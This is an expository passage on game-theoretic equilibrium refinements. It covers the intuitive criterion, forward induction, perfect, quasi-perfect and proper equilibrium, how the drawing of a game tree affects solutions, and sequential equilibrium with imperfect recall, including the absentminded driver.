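One objection to the criterion is that its reasoning stops too early. If Player 2 takes beer as proof of strength, the strong type will drink beer and only the weak type will eat quiche. Player 2 should therefore duel anyone who eats quiche. The weak type's payoff from quiche then falls from 3 to 1, while beer gives him 2, so he should drink beer too, and beer is no longer proof of strength.

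The reply is that the criterion tests whether players could go on expecting the quiche equilibrium, and the objection itself implies that they couldn't. In this game, the strong type also gains by deviating if the weak type copies him. Only one beer drinker in ten would then be weak, so Player 2 would still spare them all, and the strong type would get a payoff of 3.

This reply works less well for Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers study to show employers that they are productive. Suppose 999 workers in 1,000 produce 2 and the other produces 1, whether or not they study. Employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. An amount of education *e* costs a productive worker *e*/2 and an unproductive one *e*. If nobody studies, everyone earns 1.999.

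An unproductive worker who chose *e* = 0.0015 could get at most 1.9985, less than the 1.999 he gets in the equilibrium without education. Under the criterion, employers must therefore conclude that anyone who studies this much is productive. A productive worker would then get 1.99925, so the equilibrium without education fails. The same reasoning removes every equilibrium in which all workers study equally. In the remaining equilibrium, productive workers choose *e* = 1 and get 1.5, while unproductive workers get 1. Everyone is much worse off than with no education, and the studying only identifies the one worker in a thousand who is unproductive.

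Here copying does make the deviation unprofitable. If unproductive workers also chose *e* = 0.0015, wages would stay at 1.999 and productive workers would get 1.99825, less than before. So a productive worker who foresaw this would not study.

Cai, Riley and Ye (2006) respond to such cases in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* with a test that lets a group of similar types deviate together. It is somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion, but it avoids selecting equilibria that separate the types when separation makes no sense. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list approaches that avoid the usual criticisms by changing the model. In one, the receiver sees signals with some noise, so no signal is ever off the path. Another derives the meaning of an unused signal from how players learn over time.

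### Forward induction

Other players can also infer from a deviation what the deviator plans to do next. In one of van Damme's examples, Player 1 can take a payoff of 2, which leaves Player 2 with 0, or enter a game in which both players simultaneously choose X or Y.

| Player 1's choice after entering | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

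In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Player 1 takes the 2, and both players would choose Y if he entered. Sequential equilibrium allows this too. If Player 1 enters, Player 2 has to treat the entry as a mistake and expect him to still choose Y, as planned.

But entering and choosing Y gives Player 1 at most 1, and he has just turned down 2. The only sensible reason to enter is to choose X and hope for 3. Player 2 should choose X if she thinks the probability that he chose X is above 3/4, so Player 1 should enter.

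Forward induction means interpreting a player's past moves, whenever possible, as part of a plan that was rational for the whole game. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) uses the term for inferences about a player's intentions and for inferences about a player's private information, such as those in the intuitive criterion.

Forward induction chooses among consistent beliefs in the breakfast game, but in the entry game with X and Y it contradicts the only consistent belief, that Player 1 will choose Y. An analyst who accepts forward induction in the entry game has to give up the assumption that unexpected moves are unrelated slips. The dispute about the chain store also concerns whether an unexpected move was an error or a deliberate choice.

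### Requiring optimality under every consistent belief

Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium requires plans to be optimal under every consistent belief, so it needs no judgment about why a player deviated. It removes any equilibrium that is optimal under only some of those beliefs, such as the one in which Player 1 stays out for fear of the answer *r* in the game with Out, L and R. It also removes both equilibria of the breakfast game, leaving none. In each, Player 2 must threaten to duel anyone who eats the breakfast that nobody is supposed to eat, but she should spare him if the strong type made the mistake. In the education model, no equilibrium in which all workers study equally is agnostic.

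The intuitive criterion leaves fewer admissible beliefs, which can eliminate sequential equilibria, since each needs one suitable belief, and add agnostic equilibria, since each has to work for every admissible belief. If Player 2 may only believe that a quiche eater is weak, the beer equilibrium becomes agnostic, and both concepts select it. The equilibrium in which Player 1 takes the 2 and both players plan Y is agnostic even without a criterion, because only one belief is consistent with it.

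Where no agnostic equilibrium exists, Milchtaich lets a solution leave some actions open. It may rule out an action only if another one does at least as well under every consistent belief. In one of his examples, a $1 bill is in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows which box and names a price for telling Player 2, who can pay, or refuse and open one box, possibly after flipping a coin. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any price from 0 to 1/2. To support a price of 0.2, Player 2 only has to believe that any other price means the bill is in the blue box, which she would then open without paying.

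If every consistent belief is allowed, however, she can't rule out paying 0.4. Paying gives her 0.6 for certain, a coin flip gives her 0.5, and opening the blue box gives her nothing if Player 1 asks 0.4 only when the bill is in the yellow one. The same holds for any unexpected price below 1/2. Player 1 can therefore hope for more than 0.2, and the only payoff for him that a solution of this kind can specify is 1/2. Existence is no longer a problem, because the set of all strategy profiles always qualifies, but this also means that a solution may predict nothing.

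### Equilibria that use dominated strategies

A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better. Sequential and agnostic equilibria can both contain such strategies. In the game with Out, suppose that Out gives Player 1 a payoff of 2. If he plays L and Player 2 answers *l*, he also gets 2, and the profile is an equilibrium that reaches her information set. But L gives him 0 if she answers *r*, while Out gives him 2 whatever she does, so Out weakly dominates L. Sequential rationality compares plans only against the strategies in the equilibrium, so the risk that she answers *r* doesn't rule out L.

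A player who ignores possible mistakes can also miss the chance to profit from them. In a small game from *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007), Player 1 can end the game for 0 or let Player 2 choose between giving him 1 and giving him 0. Player 2 should give him 0, so ending the game is subgame perfect. But Player 1 loses nothing by letting Player 2 choose, and he gains 1 if Player 2 makes a mistake.

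A Nash equilibrium strategy computed by a program may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, quote a warning by Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer about strategies that only guarantee a certain result. Suppose such a strategy guarantees a player $1, and the opponent then makes a mistake that lets the player win $10,000 at once. A player following the strategy may still aim for the $1. Sequential rationality rules this out, because taking the $10,000 is better from that point on, but it doesn't help the player choose among actions that look equally good under the player's belief.

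### Whose mistakes should a player fear?

Selten's perfect equilibrium requires each action to be optimal when all players make small mistakes, including the player's own mistakes at later moves. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, requires the player's whole remaining plan to be optimal against the other players' small mistakes, and the player assumes they will make no later mistakes themselves. Two small games show the difference.

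In one example, a single player can take 1 immediately or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. If she might later choose 0 by mistake, waiting is worth slightly less than 1, so a perfect equilibrium requires her to take 1 immediately. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, she ignores the chance of her own later mistakes and may do either. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find it odd that she may wait, because waiting has no advantage.

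In the second game, Player 1 can make a choice himself or leave it to Player 2. Whoever chooses gives both players a payoff of either 1 or 0. If Player 1 expects to make a mistake 2% of the time and expects Player 2 to make one only 1% of the time, his expected payoff is 0.98 from choosing himself and 0.99 from leaving it to her. So although leaving the choice to her is weakly dominated by making the right choice himself, it can be part of a perfect equilibrium, but not of a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

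| Concept | Take 1 now or wait | Choose or let Player 2 choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Either | Either |
| Perfect | Take it now | Either |
| Quasi-perfect | Either | Choose |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | Take it now | Choose |

The last row shows Blume and Meier's own concept, in which each player allows for their own later mistakes but considers them infinitely less likely than the other players' mistakes. Every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium, and it is always quasi-perfect. It cannot always be perfect too, because in some games no perfect equilibrium is quasi-perfect. In Mertens's example, two players vote and every perfect equilibrium includes a weakly dominated strategy. He judged quasi-perfection "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

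Halpern and Moses (2018) point out in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* that the choice between single actions and whole plans makes no difference for sequential equilibrium, because the one-shot deviation principle holds there.

### Expensive mistakes are rarer

Neither perfect nor quasi-perfect equilibrium restricts which mistakes are more likely. Van Damme shows the problem with a game in which Player 1 chooses Out, T or B, and Player 2 answers without knowing whether he chose T or B.

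| Player 1's move | Player 2 answers *l* | Player 2 answers *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| T | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Without B, Player 2 would always answer *l*, and Player 1 would play T. Adding B creates a perfect equilibrium in which Player 1 stays out, because Player 2 may now think B is a more likely mistake than T and plan to answer *r*. But B is worse for Player 1 than T whatever Player 2 answers, so adding it shouldn't affect the solution.

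In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978), players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. In a sequence of fully mixed strategies, if one complete plan gives a player a lower payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, and ε goes to zero. Player 2 must then think T far more likely than B, so she answers *l*. Every proper equilibrium leads to a quasi-perfect one. For any plan with a bad action at some information set, a plan that differs only there gives a higher payoff, so the probability of bad actions goes to zero at every information set.

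Proper equilibrium also settles a case that quasi-perfect equilibrium leaves open. In Miltersen and Sørensen's game "Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning", Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Before she guesses, Bob may openly give her another penny as a gift. The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gets.

| | Alice guesses right | Alice guesses wrong |
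|---|---|---|
| Bob gives no gift | 1 | 0 |
| Bob gives a gift | 2 | 1 |

Bob should never give the gift, and he should hide heads or tails with equal probability. Without a gift, Alice should guess evenly between the two. But in one quasi-perfect equilibrium, she always guesses heads after a gift. Bob has no reason to exploit this, because he loses at least 1 if he gives a gift, compared with 1/2 on average if he doesn't. Alice's guess is optimal if Bob is slightly more likely to give a gift by mistake after hiding heads than after hiding tails. But if he gives one after hiding tails, she gets only 1. Guessing evenly would give her 1.5 on average whichever side he hid, so she loses half of what she would have gained from his mistake.

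Suppose Alice guesses heads after a gift with probability *h*. By giving a gift, Bob loses an expected total of 1 + *h* if he hid heads and 2 − *h* if he hid tails. If *h* is above 1/2, giving a gift after hiding tails is the smaller mistake, so under Myerson's rule it is far more likely. Alice should then guess tails, which contradicts *h* being above 1/2. The same argument rules out any *h* below 1/2, so in the only proper equilibrium she guesses heads and tails with equal probability.

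Proper equilibrium can even determine how often a player makes each move in a game with perfect information. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's games, Player 1 moves up or down, and he gets nothing if Player 2 then plays correctly. If she makes a mistake, she loses 1 after up and 2 after down. In the only proper equilibrium, Player 1 moves up with probability 2/3, so Player 2's expected loss from each mistake is the same before he moves (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2). If he always moved down, she would put all her effort into avoiding the mistake there. In tic-tac-toe, the same method has the first player open in the middle square with probability 1/13.

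Proper equilibrium does not capture forward induction, though. In the game with X and Y, if Player 2 plans Y, Player 1 gets a higher payoff from entering and choosing Y than from entering and choosing X. Entering and choosing Y is therefore the more likely mistake, which supports her plan. The quiche equilibrium is also proper. If Player 1 makes a plan for both types before learning which he is, quiche for both gives an average payoff of 2.1. The average is 1.8 if only the weak type drinks beer and 1.2 if only the strong type does, because the strong type's loss counts nine times as much. The weak type's mistake loses less and is therefore more likely, so Player 2 should duel a beer drinker.

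*The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree is no harder, up to polynomial factors, than finding a Nash equilibrium. The question had been open for almost two decades. Ranking complete plans seems impractical in a large tree, because a player with *d* choices between two actions can have 2^*d* plans. When the *d* choices are independent, the paper's method ranks only the *d* single mistakes, by how much payoff each loses. It gives the least harmful mistake a small probability, the next least harmful the square of that probability, and so on. The paper shows that these probabilities are compatible with some ranking of all 2^*d* plans, so the method never has to write that ranking out.

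### What "generic" leaves out

For most payoffs, the choice between perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium doesn't matter, because in any given tree all three select the same strategies. Pimienta and Shen (2010) show this in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* by combining their own result with an earlier one by Lawrence Blume and William Zame. The exceptional payoffs form a set of lower dimension, like a curve on a sheet of paper, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fall in it with probability zero.

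The game in which Player 1 can leave the choice to Player 2 is exceptional because both of his options are worth exactly 1. If her good choice were worth 1.01 to him, leaving the choice to her would be the right decision under all three concepts, and if it were worth 0.99, none of them would allow it. Pimienta and Shen use this kind of change to prove that every sequential equilibrium is a limit of nearly quasi-perfect equilibria in games with slightly different payoffs.

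The theorem doesn't cover proper equilibrium. In the game with Out, T and B, the equilibrium in which Player 1 stays out remains sequential and improper after any small change in the payoffs. The theorem doesn't reduce the number of sequential equilibria either, so in the beer-quiche game, the equilibrium in which both types choose beer and the one in which both choose quiche survive.

Many actual games also belong to the exceptional set because their rules create ties. Chess, for example, has only three results. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs at every end node add up to zero, so these games form a set of lower dimension, and the theorem does not cover them. The Christmas game is zero-sum. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved it with a standard algorithm in the Gambit software, they got the equilibrium in which Alice always guesses heads after a gift.

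## Does the answer depend on how the game tree is drawn?

Suppose Player 1 can choose Out, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or choose M or B. After M or B, Player 2 chooses *l* or *r* without knowing which of the two Player 1 chose.

| Player 1's move | Player 2 answers *l* | Player 2 answers *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 3, 3 | 1.5, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This description doesn't specify whether Player 1 picks among his three moves at once or in steps. An analyst can draw the game either way, and sequential equilibrium gives a different answer for each drawing.

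### One choice or two

In the one-step tree, Player 1 picks Out, M or B in a single move. If Player 2 gives B probability *b*, she expects 3(1 − *b*) from *l* and *b* from *r*, so *r* is optimal when *b* is at least 3/4. If she plans to answer *r*, Player 1 would get 1.5 from M and 1 from B, so he takes Out for 2. The belief *b* = 4/5 supports her plan and is consistent, because it follows if he plays M by mistake with probability 1/*n* and B with probability 4/*n*, as *n* grows. Staying out is therefore a sequential equilibrium. In another, he plays M, she answers *l*, and both get 3.

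In the two-step tree, Player 1 first chooses between Out and In. After In, he chooses between M and B. Player 2 still learns only that Player 1 didn't take Out, but the node after In now starts a proper subgame. There, M gives Player 1 more than B whichever answer Player 2 gives (3 rather than 0, or 1.5 rather than 1). Player 1 therefore plays M, Player 2 answers *l*, and Player 1 does better by choosing In than Out. Staying out is no longer part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, so it isn't part of a sequential equilibrium either.

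The two trees differ in the mistakes they allow. Suppose that in the two-step tree Player 1 plans to choose Out, and M if he ever goes In, but slips in 1 of every 100 choices. If Player 2 gets to move, she gives B a probability of only 1%, because reaching either M or B requires the same first slip, whose probability cancels. In the one-step tree, a single slip leads directly to M or B, and nothing limits how likely B is relative to M.

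Weak sequential equilibrium allows Out in both trees because it lets Player 2 believe that B was played, even though Player 1 plans to play M after In. The answers differ for this game because consistency rules out that belief in one tree and permits it in the other.

Splitting a choice into two steps doesn't always have this effect. Player 1 could first decide whether to play M and, if not, choose between Out and B. Neither choice then starts a proper subgame, he can play M by mistake at the first choice and B by mistake at the second, and Out survives. *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games* (Hillas, 1996) gives a similar pair of two-step trees, in which an equilibrium survives under one grouping of the moves but not the other.

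### Why the drawing should not matter

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that redrawings like these should not change the solution. Their argument, as van Damme presents it, starts from the normal form, a table that lists every player's complete plans and the resulting payoffs. In the two-step tree, Player 1 has four plans, because a plan that begins with Out also says what he would do after In. The two plans that begin with Out always give the same payoffs. Merging them leaves the three rows of the table above, which is also the normal form of the one-step tree.

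Once a player knows the others' plans, the normal form contains everything he needs to choose his own. If he would want to change course later, he can include the change in his plan from the start. Player 2 also learns the same fact and chooses between the same two answers in either tree. On this view, each player faces the same decision problem in both trees.

Kohlberg and Mertens went further. Because a player can always randomise, they held that adding a plan equivalent to a lottery over existing plans should not matter either. This affects the earlier game, in which Player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or enter, after which both players choose X or Y. In one sequential equilibrium, he takes the 2 because both players would choose Y after entry. Suppose he can also choose Z after entering, which gives him the 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise has the same effect as choosing X.

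| Player 1's choice after entering | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Z | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 0 |

Z is better for Player 1 than Y against either choice, so he never plays Y in the subgame. Player 2 therefore chooses X, and Player 1 enters and gets a payoff of 3. Subgame perfection now gives the same answer as forward induction, even though Player 1 could already achieve the effect of Z by tossing coins.

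However, ignoring all such changes makes it impossible to give every player a single plan. Suppose Player 1 can take 2 or enter a game in which each player picks heads or tails, and he gets 1 if they match while Player 2 gets 1 if they don't. He always takes the 2. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Player 2 would choose heads with probability 1/2. Now add a plan for Player 1 that takes the 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise chooses heads. This plan dominates heads, and to keep him indifferent between it and tails, Player 2 has to choose heads with probability 2/7:

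1.25 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 5/7 = 5/7.

Different lotteries lead to different probabilities. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore proposed that a solution should be a set of strategy profiles. Such a set can leave open what Player 2 would do after an entry that makes no sense.

### Why timing might matter

Selten had drawn the opposite conclusion in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He argued that the normal form is inadequate for studying subgame perfection, which "cannot be detected in the normal form", and used the agent normal form instead. Sequential equilibrium also depends on the tree, because every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect.

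Van Damme reports that George Mailath and colleagues later found a way to recover subgames from the normal form after all. The table for the game with M and B suggests how this could work. Player 2's choice doesn't affect the payoffs in the row for Out, so an analyst can treat the other two rows as a separate game, whether or not the tree shows a subgame there.

The timing may still matter. In the two-step tree, a Player 1 who goes In by mistake can think again before choosing between M and B, whereas in the one-step tree the mistake itself selects M or B. If players really do make such mistakes, the trees describe different situations, and Player 2 has reason to hold different beliefs in them.

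Timing also matters if different agents make the successive choices. Van Damme points out that taking the 2 is then sensible in the game with X and Y. The agent who decides whether to enter has no control over the choice between X and Y, so entering can't signal which the other agent will choose.

A concept designed for agents can give different answers depending on how the tree is drawn, even when there is only one player. In the earlier choice between taking 1 now and waiting, the tree-based proper equilibrium that Ganzfried computes requires the player to take the 1 now, as perfect equilibrium does. If she picks among the three outcomes (1, 1 and 0) in a single move, the concept allows either outcome worth 1.

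### Equilibria that work in every tree

Proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are much rarer than milder ones, partly removes the dependence on how the tree is drawn. Van Damme in 1984, and Kohlberg and Mertens in 1986, proved that a proper equilibrium of the normal form produces the outcome of a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. Van Damme proved the stronger result that the outcome is quasi-perfect in every such tree.

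In the game with M and B, the plan B always gives Player 1 a lower payoff than M, so its probability is at most ε times that of M. Player 2's belief in B is then at most ε/(1 + ε), far below the 3/4 required for her to answer *r*. This eliminates the equilibrium in which Player 1 stays out, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how to draw the tree. Selten's perfect equilibrium, applied to the normal form, would still accept it, because it allows Player 1 to be four times as likely to play B by mistake as M.

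The proof extends the earlier argument that proper equilibria are quasi-perfect, in which a plan with a bad action has a lower payoff than a counterpart that switches to a best action. This comparison applies in every tree with the same normal form, because a single sequence of mistakes over complete plans determines how often each action occurs in all of them. If the player has *K* plans, the bad action's share of play at an information set is at most *K*ε, which goes to zero. The beliefs come from the same sequence of mistakes, so they are consistent.

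An analyst who cares only about the normal form can therefore use proper equilibrium without choosing a tree, and one who cares about sequential rationality gets it in whichever tree is right. But an analyst who thinks the one-step tree is correct loses the equilibrium with Out, which sequential rationality and consistency allow there. Proper equilibrium also doesn't give Kohlberg and Mertens everything they asked for. In the game with X and Y, taking the 2 is part of a proper equilibrium, but adding the lottery Z changes the normal form and eliminates that equilibrium.

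Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1997), in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?*, proved a converse: a strategy profile is proper if a single sequence of mistakes makes it quasi-perfect in every tree with the same normal form. Hillas proves this by constructing a tree from the sequence. Each player first decides whether to choose among the most likely plans, then whether to choose among the next most likely, and so on. If a mistake that greatly lowers a player's payoff is too likely, it comes too early in this tree, and quasi-perfection fails there.

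Hillas also shows that the converse is false if the sequence can vary from tree to tree. In his counterexample, Player 2 has a bad plan Y and two better ones, W and X. Properness rules out the equilibrium because it requires Y to be much rarer than both W and X. But in each tree, some mistakes satisfy quasi-perfection while violating one of these two requirements, so the equilibrium is quasi-perfect in every tree without being proper.

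### Finding proper equilibria from one tree

The normal form makes proper equilibrium independent of the tree, but the normal form is usually far too large to write down. The standard method, due to Kohlberg and Mertens, sorts a player's plans from best to worst and gives each a probability proportional to a higher power of ε than the one before. Zhang and colleagues prove that calculating the resulting probability of even a single action can be extremely hard, because it may require counting the plans that are better than every plan that includes the action. For a player with many independent yes-or-no choices, this amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit, which has no known fast method.

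Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, avoid listing plans by using sequences, which record only the player's own actions so far. The value of a sequence is the highest expected payoff of any plan that includes it. A fully mixed strategy passes their test if a sequence with a lower value always has at most ε times the probability of one with a higher value.

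In their example, Player 1 chooses E or C, and Player 2 chooses *l* or *r* without seeing his choice. After C, he learns her choice and replies to it. E gives him 0 against *l* and 6 against *r*. After C, his good reply pays 4 against *l* and 5 against *r*, while his bad reply pays 2 and 1. If Player 2 is equally likely to choose *l* or *r*, the values are:

| Player 1's sequence | Best plan that includes it | Value |
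|---|---|---|
| C, then either good reply | Good replies to both | (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 |
| C, then the bad reply to *l* | Good reply to *r* | (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 |
| E | E | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 |
| C, then the bad reply to *r* | Good reply to *l* | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 |

The bad reply to *l* must therefore be a much more likely mistake than E, and E a much more likely mistake than the bad reply to *r*. These comparisons involve actions in different parts of the tree. Comparing only actions at the same information set would define a weaker concept, quasi-proper equilibrium.

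Hou and colleagues prove that the limits of strategies that pass this test, as ε goes to zero, are exactly the proper equilibria of the normal form. Zhang and colleagues independently found an equivalent characterisation and used it to show that proper equilibria are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria. For a player with 20 independent choices between two actions, the test compares 41 sequences, including the empty one, instead of 1,048,576 plans.

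The choice of tree doesn't affect the result. In the game with M and B, "In, then B" in the two-step tree has the same value as B in the one-step tree, and likewise for M. But the method does need some tree. Zhang and colleagues show that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in a broader class of games, where linear inequalities describe each player's strategies and there may be no tree.

Hou and colleagues also turned their characterisation into two path-following methods. One rewards mixing with a logarithmic term and the other with an entropy term, and both gradually reduce the reward. They tested both on 20 random games of each size. The logarithmic method solved every small and medium game. In the two largest settings, with three players and about 700 unknowns, it failed in one game out of 20, while the entropy method never finished within the time and step limits. The game with E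 and C has three proper equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the methods find.

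## What happens when a player can forget?

The results so far depend on perfect recall. Battigalli (1997) notes that game theorists have treated it as part of rationality, especially since Selten's paper of 1975. But Halpern and Pass (2022) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that halfway through a hand, most bridge players can't remember all the bidding and every card. A forgetful "player" can also be a team whose members share a goal but can't talk to each other, so that one acts without knowing what another saw. Other players forget by design. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions an AI driving assistant that takes over when a motorist makes a serious error, but may not store information about the motorist.

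### Why the early plan and the later plan agree

Players with perfect recall never forget what they did or knew. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that they can also always tell their past, present and future decisions apart.

If a player with perfect recall changes her plan from information set *I* onwards, the change affects only plays that pass through *I*. Her gain at the start is her gain at *I* times the probability of reaching *I*, so a plan that is best at the start is still best at every information set it reaches.

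Forgetting can break this argument in two ways. A later information set may follow two different earlier ones, so that changing the player's choice there helps after one and hurts after the other. An information set may also follow itself, in which case the player's choice there affects how often she returns to it.

### Forgetting what one knew

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example of the first problem. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. The game's only player sees this move and either stops or continues. If he continues, he forgets what chance did and must then choose L or R.

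| Chance's move | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

His best plan is to stop after left, continue after right, and choose R. It gives him 2 or 4 with equal probability, so 3 on average. The reverse plan, to continue after left, stop after right and choose L, averages 2.5.

Suppose he follows the best plan and chance moves left. He knows this, and he would get 3 instead of 2 by continuing with L, so he prefers a different plan. But if he planned to choose L, he would want to change to R whenever chance moved right. No plan is optimal at both of his early nodes, so the game, which Halpern and Pass call "match nature", has no sequential equilibrium under the standard definition.

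Halpern and Pass object that the standard definition considers changes the player can't make. A player who chooses L after left and R after right takes different actions at two nodes of one information set. He could do this only if he remembered that he had changed his plan, and then he would know which node he was at. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2018), they point out that even under the original plan, a player who remembers that he planned to stop after left can work out, when he chooses between L and R, that chance moved right.

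Whether the change is possible depends on what the forgetting represents. Battigalli lets a player revise later actions only at information sets that the original plan would not have reached. Here the original plan reaches the choice between L and R, so after left the player has to treat R as fixed. Continuing would then give him −6, so he stops. Piccione and Rubinstein reply with the example of an officer on a battlefield who sees the enemy and may be unable to describe their position to the artillery, but can still send an order to fire. If such an order can get through, the revised plan is feasible.

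### The absentminded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so both belong to a single information set. Piccione and Rubinstein call it absentmindedness when one course of play can go through the same information set more than once.

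If he can't randomise, the best he can do is never exit, for a payoff of 1. If he exits with probability *p* each time, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "never exit" wouldn't help, because neither plan ever gets him home. Kuhn's theorem, which makes the two ways of randomising equivalent, requires perfect recall.

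Now suppose that he has adopted the plan with *p* = 1/3 and comes to an exit. In 900 such trips he would reach the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times, so he believes he is at the first with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. If he changed his exit probability to *p* for the rest of the trip, he would expect

3/5 × (1 + 2*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (1 + 3*p*) = 1 + 2.4*p* − 1.8*p*².

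| Driver's choice on reaching an exit | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Keep exiting with probability 1/3 | 8/5 |
| Exit now | 2/5 × 4 = 8/5 |
| Continue now, then exit with probability 1/3 | 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 |
| Exit with probability 2/3, now and at any later exit | 9/5 |

Changing the whole plan looks better, although he has learned nothing. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed. If he acted on this calculation at every exit, he would exit with probability 2/3 each time, and his expected payoff at the start would be only 1, the same as if he never exited.

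It is also odd that the driver expects 8/5 at an exit but only 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that he would accept 4/3 as a fair price for the game before setting off but refuse it at an exit. The 900 trips earn 1,200 in total, all of it from trips that go past the first exit. Those trips visit both exits, so they count twice in an average over the 1,500 visits, which gives 2,400/1,500 = 8/5.

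### Does the driver control the next exit?

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that there is no paradox. At each exit, the driver can decide only what to do there. He can coordinate his choices at the two exits only before he sets off. He should therefore compare exiting now with continuing now, and since both give an expected payoff of 8/5, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

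In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept this assumption as plausible, but not as the only way to read the game. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-time event with no bearing on his later behaviour, when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. If he expects to carry a new plan forward, the only plan he would never want to change is to exit with probability 5/9. Under that plan he believes he is at the first exit with probability 9/13, and the best exit probability for the rest of the trip is again 5/9. But the plan's expected payoff at the start is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

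Other responses also arrive at 1/3, by different arguments. Halpern assumed that a driver who reconsiders is at the first exit, which makes the original plan optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reconsiders and confirms his plan could equally well be at the second. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. Their only symmetric equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3. In another equilibrium, which a single driver can't reproduce, one agent always exits and the other never does. Its average payoff is 2, because the agent who exits comes second half the time.

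The game tree doesn't specify when a player makes a decision or how long the decision lasts. This makes no difference when players have perfect recall, but Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that several analyses are reasonable when they don't.

### Committing to a plan or reconsidering it

Halpern and Pass base their definition of sequential equilibrium on commitment. In their *ex ante* version, a player chooses a plan before the game, remembers it and can't change it. At each information set, the plan must do at least as well as any plan that differs from it only at that set and at sets whose nodes all come after that set.

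In match nature, this rule removes the objection to the best plan. The choice between L and R can also follow the right node, so the player can't change it after left. He can only switch from stopping to continuing with R, which would give him −6.

But the reverse plan would pass too, because it has him stop after right, where continuing and then playing L would give him −2 instead of 2. Halpern and Pass therefore let a player make changes from several information sets at once. Together, the left and right nodes precede every node in the last set, so the player can compare the reverse plan's 2.5 with the best plan's 3, and the reverse plan fails. The one-shot deviation principle no longer holds, because the reverse plan fails even though changing any single action would not improve it.

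Under this definition, every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In games with perfect recall, the definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's. The existence result requires a broader kind of strategy, in which a player may draw a behaviour strategy at random and then follow it.

For the driver, Halpern and Pass define a belief as the probability that play reaches a node at some point, given that it reaches the information set. Under the plan with *p* = 1/3, these probabilities are 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second, and they don't have to add up to 1. The driver calculates his payoff from his first visit. This is the same calculation he made in the bar, so he keeps his plan.

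Halpern and Pass's *interim* version lets players reconsider during the game. They model this as a different game, in which the player gets an opportunity to reconsider with a small probability ε at each decision and remembers any change of plan. As ε shrinks, the driver's best plan approaches exiting with probability 1/3 normally and 2/3 after an opportunity to reconsider. The two probabilities apply at separate information sets, so they don't conflict. But neither the driver's game nor match nature has an equilibrium in which reconsidering leaves the plan unchanged.

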